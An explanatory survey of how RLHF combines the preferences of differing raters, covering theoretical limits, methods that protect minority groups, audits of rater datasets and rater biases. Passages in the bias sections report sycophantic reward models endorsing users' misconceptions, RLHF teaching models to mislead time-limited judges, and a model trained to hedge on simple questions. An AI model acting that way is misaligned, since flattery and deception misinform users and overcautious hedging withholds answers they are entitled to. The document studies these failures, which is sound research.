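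A different voting rule would not remove all such problems. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two options shouldn't depend on what people think of a third, which the Borda count violates. Qiu proves versions of the theorem for decisions based on samples, so collecting more data doesn't remove this limit.

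#### How much people care

Error-free comparisons contain no direct information about how strongly anyone feels. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a college admissions chatbot that asks customers whether they like seeing information about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. If 80% of the customers are well off, most feedback will favour other content, and the chatbot will learn to mention the grants less. The majority will avoid a small annoyance, but the others may lose their chance of affording college.

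In general, a better algorithm can't recover the average benefit from the same data. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that for any method that learns from such comparisons, there is some population for which it gets the order of average benefits wrong, even with unlimited data. However, if people's departures from the average are random in the same way for every answer, the learned order normally matches the order of the averages. Random carelessness fits that condition fairly well, but a need for financial aid doesn't, because it affects only some answers and some people.

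Real raters are inconsistent, however, and their inconsistency can be informative. Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer $a$ by 1 unit and 40% prefer answer $b$ by 10 units, measured on the scale of Bradley–Terry scores. On average, $b$ is better by 3.4 units. If everyone chooses without error, $a$ wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model gets it wrong. If each person instead chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, the share for $a$ is

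$$0.6\,\sigma(1) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.6 \times 0.73 + 0.4 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.44$$

and $b$ comes out ahead. People with a mild preference for $a$ pick $b$ about a quarter of the time, while those who feel strongly almost never slip.

This correction is limited. If the group with strong feelings made up only 20% of the population, $b$ would still be better on average, by 1.2 units, but $a$ would win 58% of comparisons. A preference of 10 units looks almost the same in the data as one of 5 or 100, since nobody can choose $b$ more than 100% of the time. The correction also assumes that errors reflect weak preferences, but a rater who hurries will look indifferent about things that matter a great deal to them.

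Giving more influence to people with strong feelings isn't always desirable either. *Distributional Preference Learning* warns that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How much can RLHF lose?

Much of the theory judges a pooled result by average utility, meaning how much people value an answer, averaged over the population. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that this standard follows from widely accepted axioms, though the theorem behind the argument concerns gambles and the paper applies it to fixed outcomes. The results that follow will be less convincing to anyone who doubts that one person's utility can be compared with another's.

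Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how far a training method can fall short of the best permitted model. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted model could provide, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the average utility they might have had. They assume that every utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and that a rater chooses answer $x$ over answer $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x) - u(y)))$. The number $\kappa$ (the papers write $\beta$) measures how reliably people pick the answer they like better.

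Some distortion is unavoidable when each rater supplies a single comparison. Let $\kappa = 5$. Suppose that 20% of people value answer $a$ at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80% value $a$ at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The average utility of $a$ is 0.20, and that of any other answer is 0.08. Yet $a$ wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always picks it and the majority, who hardly care, pick it 38% of the time. The other answers tie among themselves as well. If there are many of them, no method can find $a$ except by luck, however much data it has. In general the unavoidable distortion is

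$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

Collecting several comparisons from each rater might reveal the minority's pattern, but Gölz and colleagues show that it does not improve the standard methods' worst case.

If nothing limits how far training can move the model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that figure. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), achieves the unavoidable minimum distortion. It drops the single score and looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes.

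| $\kappa$ | Chance that a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion, which NLHF matches | Upper limit for RLHF with free movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion rises with $\kappa$ because more reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

Developers normally limit how far the model can drift from its starting point, and RLHF can then do much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, illustrated here with $\kappa = 5$. Suppose that 97% of people value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0, while 3% value $b$ at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, which usually wins, but $b$ beats it 3.6% of the time and $a$ only 3.2%, because the minority reliably picks $b$. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$. This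 does no harm if the trained model can give answer $c$. But if the starting model hardly ever produces $c$, and the limit on drift keeps it that way, RLHF moves the model towards $b$, which has an average utility of 0.03, rather than $a$, which has 0.19. At $\kappa = 10$, in a similar case with a far smaller minority, the two utilities differ by a factor of about 500. The worst-case gap grows exponentially with $\kappa$, while NLHF's guarantee stays the same as before.

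*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Nika Haghtalab, is more favourable to RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the preference data and the starting model, such as data full of an answer that the model hardly ever gives. The team studied a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards and put a bound $B$ on the mismatch, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting model's output. An answer 1,000 times as common in the data has a log ratio of about 7. In a setting that they consider representative, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\kappa B$. When the data and the starting model match, it is of order $\kappa$, the best possible apart from a constant factor. In their plain-language summary, they conclude that RLHF doesn't usually break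 down just because users differ.

The two results are compatible because Gölz and colleagues allowed any mismatch and left the matched case open, while Oko and colleagues limited the mismatch. The milder result therefore fits a developer that collects comparisons between its own model's answers, and the harsher one is a warning to anyone who reuses comparisons between the answers of very different models. Both results describe worst cases, not what happens in an actual product. The sampling assumption matters more for a skewed pool of raters. Gölz and colleagues draw every rater at random from the population, so their guarantees don't cover users who resemble none of the raters.

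### Rules that protect the worst-off group

A model can do well on average and still do very badly for a minority. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model must fall short of what would suit a group with distinctive preferences. Their lower bound on this shortfall rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the ratings falls.

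In an experiment, they used GPT-4 to play raters with two opposed sets of preferences, and trained a reward model on different mixtures. The share of choices that it predicted correctly was:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage had occurred by the time the ratio reached 2:1. At 10:1 the reward model did worse than chance for the minority, so training on its scores would tend to push a language model away from what that group wanted.

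Chakraborty and colleagues propose giving each group its own reward model. Their method doesn't need demographic labels, but it does need to know which choices came from the same rater. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated raters of two types, everyone was in the right group after four rounds. The language model then learns to maximise the score of whichever group is doing worst:

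$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. At each step the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected score and adjusts the language model to raise that score. The groups' sizes don't appear in the formula, so a skewed pool doesn't matter as long as it contains enough data from each group to learn its reward model.

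On the same pair of preferences, GPT-4 judged the resulting model's answers better than the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. With a single reward model trained on the 10:1 mixture, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. Protecting the minority did not lower the majority's figure in this case, but the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the answers.

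The rule is harder to defend when preferences conflict. A tiny group that dislikes nearly everything could determine the model's behaviour for everyone, and whoever defines the groups decides who can count as worst off. The groups' scores also can't be compared without a convention that the preference data don't supply. Bradley–Terry data determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well but could change which group counts as worst off. *MPO* (2025) adds that competing objectives make training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

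#### When the worst-off group is also small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF also gives small groups unreliable reward models, because it learns each group's preferences from that group's ratings alone. Training then optimizes the language model for a poor estimate of what the small group prefers. When they repeated an experiment with film reviews, the minority came close to parity with the majority only once it made up about 20% of the data.

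SharedRep-RLHF addresses this by learning a set of shared traits, such as a liking for correct answers, from everyone's ratings. It uses each group's own ratings only to learn how much weight that group gives each trait, so the error in a small group's reward model depends on the size of the whole dataset. The proof assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of features and that the developer already knows who belongs to which group.

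In the film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. With a minority of 1%, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a model trained on the true preferences. It still improved the minority's score when the minority grew to 20%. The results were less clear on school mathematics problems, where the majority cared mostly about brevity, the minority cared mostly about detailed, step-by-step explanation, and the two shared only a modest interest in the right answer.

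| Minority's share of the data | Minority's score, MaxMin-RLHF | Minority's score, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Once the minority's share reached 15%, MaxMin-RLHF did better. This is probably because borrowing from the majority helps a group with little data of its own but hurts a group that has enough, especially if the two have opposite preferences. MaxMin-RLHF's scores also fluctuate as the minority grows, so small differences between the columns don't mean much. Both tests used only preferences generated by formulas, and real groups may not divide so neatly into shared and separate traits.

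#### Proportions and separate answers

A developer could aim for proportional results instead of maximising an average or a minimum. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* describes a method whose results follow the shares of opinion among the raters, so that a 60–40 split doesn't produce a far more lopsided result. The method infers the possible shares from the comparisons. Because these are the raters' shares, in the example of the grieving user it would aim for the pool's 60% instead of the population's 45%.

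All these rules are compromises if everyone has to use the same model. Suppose that two equally large groups prefer different answers, and each values its own at 1 and the other's at 0. Any fixed mix of the two answers has an average utility of 0.5, while a model that knew each user's group could reach 1. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use group membership in this way to extend NLHF's guarantee to every group on a list at once, including overlapping groups. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. In the group that fared worst, the best fixed mix of coffees would have provided 28% more utility than NLHF, but only 8% more than their method.

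The guarantee still requires enough raters from each group. Specifying more groups only slightly increases the number of raters needed, but that number is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample must be about ten times as large as if it made up 10%.

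## Audits of published datasets: who rated and what biases the ratings carry

Researchers need a record of who made each choice to weight raters, train a reward model for each group, or calculate an effective sample size. Most of the influential early datasets lack this record.

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset is typical. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to chat with a model and pick the better of two answers at each turn. Each published record contains both versions of the conversation and shows which one the rater chose, but not which other choices the same rater made. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) released the work of a much larger group of volunteers, also without individual raters' choices. Two later projects set out to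 provide this information: *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset.

| Dataset | Raters | Size | Where raters come from | Languages | Demographics reported | Rater IDs released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | About 33,000 prompts, with 6 to 36 pairs each | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | Over 96% English | Survey of 19 raters | No |
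| HH (2022) | About 20 people made roughly 80% of the data | 169,352 comparisons | Mainly the US | English | Survey of some raters | No |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Over 13,000 volunteers | Over 10,000 branching conversations | Open to anyone online | 35 | Survey of 226 volunteers | Only for the authors of messages |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 68,371 scored answers in 8,011 conversations | Born in 75 countries | English | A detailed profile of each rater | Yes, under pseudonyms |
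| Community Alignment (2026) | Over 3,000 | 233,319 comparisons | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Age, gender, ethnicity and others | Yes |

The demographic figures for the older datasets are based on little data. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The figure for OpenAssistant, 89.1% male, is based on fewer than 2% of its volunteers.

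HH is large, but a few people made most of its comparisons. If 20 raters made 135,000 comparisons and $\rho$ is 0.05, as in the earlier example of repeated ratings, those comparisons are worth at most $20/0.05 = 400$ independent ones for estimating an average view. PRISM has less than half as many ratings, but each person supplied only about 46, so with the same $\rho$ its ratings are worth roughly 21,000 independent ones. The true $\rho$ could differ substantially between the datasets, since HH raters compared pairs and PRISM raters moved a slider, but it would have to differ enormously to make the two estimates equally precise.

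Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online panel for paid research. They matched their British and American samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, although some skew remained. For other countries, they set up 33 separate national studies so that those with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate the sample. They acknowledge that the full sample still leans white, Western and educated. Zhang and colleagues balanced Community Alignment's raters on age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. Their paper also reports a separate survey of a nationally representative sample of 15,000 people, who did not produce the dataset.

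### What the leading companies disclose

Outsiders know much less about the raters behind the most widely used models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 pieces of information that a developer could publish. The average score was 31% on the 12 that concern how a company acquired its data. Google scored 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero. IBM scored 100%, so a developer can disclose all of this information, though IBM sells mainly to other companies and has less at stake in the competition for consumers.

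Three of the 12 items concern people who create or rate data: which suppliers they work for, what instructions they receive, and their pay, location and protections. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no points on any of the three for its model o3 and lists each as "Not disclosed". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* also gives Anthropic zero on all three for Claude 4. Anthropic did disclose that it uses in-house teams and outside vendors, hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and sets standards for those workers' wellbeing, but it treats further details as proprietary.

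A company could earn full marks without fully disclosing who rated its data. To earn the point for labour practices, it must name any country where at least a quarter of its data workers live, but it doesn't have to report their age, religion or politics.

European law now requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form with sections for public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and other data, but no field for who rated answers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data as a type of text but doesn't describe the people who supplied them. Anthropic adds that it may train on feedback from users who press its thumbs-up and thumbs-down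 buttons, and on its own employees' use of internal models. Neither group is likely to resemble users in general. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives no more detail about raters.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades summaries of models' training data. By early December 2026 it had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+. The grades cover training data of every kind, so even a summary with an A might include nothing about raters.

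*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several answers. Sometimes the contractor also sees a summary of the user's earlier chats, including where the user may live. InstructGPT's contractors had no such context and had to guess. The extra detail should make the ratings better suited to real users, but it reduces those users' privacy. OpenAI filters out personal information first but acknowledges that some gets through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

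Google has said that suppliers employ its raters and temporarily assign them to its products, and that the ratings are one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems work. Casilli reproduces this statement from the *Guardian* in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

### Raters who hand the work to AI

Knowing who the raters are is of limited use if they have a chatbot do the work. In September 2026 several outlets repeated a story, first reported by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* for 404 Media, that people training OpenAI's models had used AI to do it. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people, and obtained internal documents. Two of the three said companies had dismissed people for using AI, and one of them described seeing it "all the time".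 Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

This is good evidence that the practice exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because the contractors gave impressions rather than counts. Their work also includes written criticism, so they may have used AI more often for the comments than for the ratings. Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. An earlier study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023), estimated that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers had used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. Summarising takes more effort than picking an answer, so those workers were probably more tempted to use one than raters are.

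A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. To compare the effects, suppose 70% of honest raters prefer the secular reply to the grieving user. If a tenth of the pool picks at random, the recorded share drops to 68%, and the main effect is noise. If those raters instead reverse their real preferences, the share drops to 66%. If they copy a chatbot that always favours the religious reply, it drops to 63%. The chatbot will lean the same way on similar prompts, so copying its verdicts can train a new model to share its preferences.

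The instructions that Cox obtained tell reviewers to catch offenders by looking for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and by judging the overall pattern. They forbid automatic detectors as unreliable, with good reason. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) found in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by people taking an English-language exam as AI-written. Human reviewers who look for stilted or formulaic prose could make the same mistake and remove honest raters whose first language isn't English from the pool.

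### Length and formatting

Raters who do the work themselves may still respond to the wrong things. The cheapest way to check is to regress their choices on features of the answers:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \big(f_k(a) - f_k(b)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f_k(a)$ is the value of feature $k$ for answer $a$, such as its word count or number of bullet points. The weight $w_k$ measures how strongly that feature predicts the choice when the other listed features are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a few measurable features in place of a learned score.

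Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, used a regression to separate the effects of style from model strength in votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The style features were length, headings, lists and bold type. Length had a coefficient of 0.249 per standard deviation, so a visitor would pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers about 56% of the time if the length difference was one standard deviation. The coefficients for the formatting features were about a tenth as large. When the regression controlled for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

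Small biases like these can have large effects after training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length, and this reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had achieved over the starting model. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured formats such as lists, links, bold text and emojis. Biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a strong preference for a format.

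Regression can't show that length itself made raters prefer an answer. One answer about a medicine may be longer than another because it includes a warning that the other left out. To separate a feature's effect from that of the content, researchers edit the feature and keep the content as constant as they can. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Reward models preferred the version with the exaggerated feature in more than 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with people's in about 40%. The five features' average correlation with human preferences was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model's preferences.

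People in that study did not much like padding when they could compare a padded answer with a plain version of it. The reward models had still learned to score padding highly, probably because the padded answers in ordinary training data often had other merits. Some of what looks like poor judgment by raters may therefore come from how developers built the comparison pairs.

There are several remedies:

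- **Limit the length.** Kirk and colleagues told their models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly so that length wouldn't sway the scores. The price is that PRISM can teach a model little about long explanations, essays or code.
- **Adjust statistically.** Adding style terms to the regression costs almost nothing and works on old data. It also takes credit away from answers that are longer for a good reason, because the formula can't tell a useful paragraph from a useless one.
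- **Add balanced pairs.** Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models further on edited pairs in which the padded version loses. The rate of conflict with human choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on a standard test of reward models. Someone has to name each bias in advance and write examples of it, and most of the conflict remained.

Filtering out the biased pairs is less promising here, because if less than 1% of the data can instil a preference for a format, a filter has to catch almost every such pair.

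### Confident answers that are wrong

Checking facts takes raters longer than noticing formatting. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to score answers overall and, separately, to mark specific kinds of error. When they regressed the overall scores on the errors, refusals and irrelevance had the most weight, and factual errors had much less.

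The team then asked models to write answers in a more or less assertive tone and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with those of experts who checked more carefully. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors than the experts did, and they missed more when the tone was assertive. They often failed to notice mistakes, which rules out explaining the first result as people noticing mistakes but not minding them. Asking the same raters a separate question about accuracy won't fully solve the problem, since tone affects those answers too.

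*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined preference datasets used in post-training and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge answers. RLHF made them more likely to accept the model's wrong answers, by 24.1% on questions about long passages and 18.3% on programming problems, but did not make the model better at either task. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found experimentally that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate.

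A developer could tell raters to reward caution. OpenAI gave its raters a similar instruction for InstructGPT and suspected that this had trained the model to hedge even on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin. Expert raters are a better remedy for questions of fact, but they are scarce and cost more. On other questions, a rater who disagrees with an expert need not be wrong, so it is hard to interpret Bai and colleagues' finding that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons.

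### Agreement with the user

The preference for answers that tell users what they want to hear is subtler, because the rater is often the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's stated beliefs, and then fitted a regression of the kind described above. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, though it raised an answer's chance of being chosen by only a few percentage points when the other features were equal.

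The same paper tested what a reward model had learned from such data. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which the user confidently stated one. The reward model for Claude 2 scored an answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, the endorsement outscored even a correction with a helpful explanation almost half the time. People did better than the reward model but still chose the endorsement in a fair number of cases.

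The regression uses real conversations, but GPT-4 supplied the labels, and a user who is right will naturally prefer an answer that agrees. The misconceptions remove that ambiguity because the user is always wrong, but they are artificial. The two results are similar enough to make the bias hard to dismiss.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) widened the definition of sycophancy to include answers that protect a user's self-image, such as reassuring someone who has plainly behaved badly. They found that existing preference datasets also reward these answers. Because people sometimes need warmth, it is harder to call every such preference a mistake than it is when raters favor answers that affirm a false belief about the world.

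OpenAI has changed its instructions, and the contractors in Cox's account now check whether ChatGPT's answers are sycophantic, a known problem since the company withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. This check depends on raters recognising flattery, which is easier in someone else's conversation than in their own. It also means that whoever writes the guide, rather than users, decides how much warmth is too much.

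A developer can also use balanced pairs, showing raters the same question once from a user who believes the claim and once from a user who doubts it, and keeping only the answers that are right in both versions. This works well for claims with a known answer. Political opinions have no known answer, so the most a developer can ask is that the model treat both users alike.

### Dialect and harm labels

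Most evidence on dialect bias comes from an older kind of data, in which people label offensive posts to train filters. People who rate chatbot responses for safety answer much the same question, and models trained on either kind of data can learn the same prejudice.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that raters in several widely used datasets were more likely to label a tweet toxic if it contained features of African American English. Filters trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. In an experiment, raters who were told that a tweet was probably in African American English were significantly less likely to find it offensive. The tweets themselves were unchanged, so at least part of the original rating had been a reaction to unfamiliar dialect.

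Raters' own views also affect their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. If a pool had many such raters, a toxicity filter trained on their ratings would be stricter with Black users and more lenient with people who insult them.

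Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models on texts in mainstream English paired with versions in African American Language, some written by people and some translated by machine. The models matched human preferences about four percentage points less often on the African American Language versions and tended to score them lower. They also favoured answers in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language. These results show that the bias reaches the models that steer training. They don't establish how much of it came from raters, because a reward model starts from a language model that may have already learned the bias from internet text.

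Telling raters about the dialect only requires a change to the instructions, but someone first has to identify the dialect correctly, and the note might lead raters to excuse a threat written in it. Recruiting raters who speak the dialect avoids both problems, but it costs more, takes longer and again raises the question of how many speakers are needed to show how they differ among themselves.

### Which values a dataset expresses

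The audits so far start from a suspected bias. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of human values drawn from philosophy and ethics. The researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand with the value each expressed, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on HH and two other datasets used to train assistants. Wisdom, knowledge and the search for information dominated all three datasets, while wellbeing, justice, and human and animal rights were the least common.

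A count of the values expressed in a preference dataset mostly reflects what people asked about, so a low count for justice doesn't show that the raters cared little about it. If people ask for recipes in 1,000 prompts and about prison reform in 10, knowledge will dominate the count even if the raters care about justice. Learning what the raters valued requires comparing the answers they chose with the ones they rejected.

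In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven preference datasets for features that predict raters' choices, without starting from a predefined list. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a text's numerical representation into features that people can describe, and applied it to the difference between the two answers in each pair. A small number of features accounted for most of what a full reward model could predict.

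Raters in one dataset could favour a feature that raters in another disliked. Reddit users preferred informal answers and jokes, while the raters in HH and PRISM marked them down. Visitors to Chatbot Arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. A developer who pools these datasets will get a compromise that depends on how many comparisons each contributes. When the researchers reversed the harmful votes in the Arena data and retrained, a measure of safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance. This repair is efficient, but it overrules the visitors, which is easy to defend for instructions on hurting people and much harder to defend for a joke in poor taste.

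### When cleaning removes people

Many developers clean their data by discarding comparisons on which raters disagree, because they assume disagreement indicates error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested that assumption by sorting the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories. Most disagreements came from vague prompts or raters' different tastes in style, and a minority came from plain mistakes.

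Filtering by rater agreement removes minority preferences just as it removes mistakes. Suppose three raters judge every comparison and the developer keeps only the unanimous ones. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of making a mistake, all three will be right in 51.2% of cases and all three wrong in 0.8%. The error rate among the remaining comparisons is therefore $0.8/52 \approx 1.5\%$. Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 20% of people would choose the religious reply to a grieving user. The same filter cuts the religious choice from 20% of the data to 1.5%, which makes the public look nearly unanimous.

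Dropping raters who often disagree with the majority, like dropping comparisons, can remove minority views from a dataset. A careless rater who picks at random will agree with the majority about half the time, while a devout rater in a mostly secular pool might agree 65% of the time. A developer that requires 70% agreement will exclude both. That threshold is not extreme, since InstructGPT's carefully selected contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

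More raters per comparison make the difference easier to see. A view that 20% of people hold will be missing from about half of all comparisons with three raters each, but from only about 11% with ten. Zhang and colleagues obtained at least ten raters for 2,582 of their sets of answers, and 44% of their ratings come with a written explanation, which can show whether a dissenter had a reason. Both features are expensive, so a fixed budget covers fewer prompts.

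Rater IDs allow an easier test. A developer can show each rater a few comparisons twice and check whether they make the same choice. Someone who clicks at random will repeat an earlier choice about half the time, while a rater with a settled minority view should do so far more often. Nobody can run this test on HH because it has no rater IDs.

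## Rating studies: how far people differ and how steady each person is

Several research teams have used ratings linked to details about the raters to check whether groups of people judge answers differently, and whether each person would give the same rating twice. Some found clear differences between age groups or regions. Others found that a person's age, gender or nationality is almost no help in predicting how they will rate an answer. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a gap between two groups' averages can matter a great deal to a developer and still be nearly useless for predicting one person's rating.

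### Topics and rankings in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in November and December 2023. They surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about their backgrounds, their values and how a chatbot should behave. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that 1,396 of them went on to talk to the chatbots. Each person was supposed to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on a topic that reflected their values, and two on a topic that people in their community argue over. Up to four of the project's 21 language models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that raters couldn't see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two possible replies at each turn.

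Kirk and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations. Their British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. In other countries, they balanced only gender, and only where they could.

Because the raters chose their own subjects, two people rarely rated the same answer. A group might seem to dislike a model only because its members had asked about things the model handles badly. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked first at who raised which topics. Software sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics, and a regression estimated how gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion affected the chance of raising each one. About 11% of the estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity,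 and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. Topics also depended on the instructions. Raters brought up abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict when asked for something controversial, and recipes and popular culture when given a free choice.

People from different backgrounds still asked about many of the same things. Among small clusters of near-identical messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random draws would be. One cluster, on whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven non-religious people. Raters who had asked the same thing still disagreed about the answers, so differences in topic can't explain all the differences in scores.

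The second case study ranked the models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, balanced across the three conversation types. A model's score is the share of time an imaginary walker would spend on it while moving from model to model, tending to step towards whichever wins more comparisons. The ranking changed with the topic. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in free conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse. The ranking also changed with the people included. PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, Llama 7B fell seven among people in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among people in Africa.

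Random samples of 100 people were also so noisy that no model stood out clearly among the top ten, so some of the regional moves probably reflect how few people a region contributed. Rankings also exaggerate differences between nearly tied models, since a tiny change in the sample can drop a model below a rival it beats 51% of the time. Length, formatting, refusals and similar features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and much of the rest may come from content, personal taste and chance. The ranking also differed from Chatbot Arena's. A third case study found that models chosen using samples from one group tended to suit people outside that group less well.

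### Many raters for the same conversations

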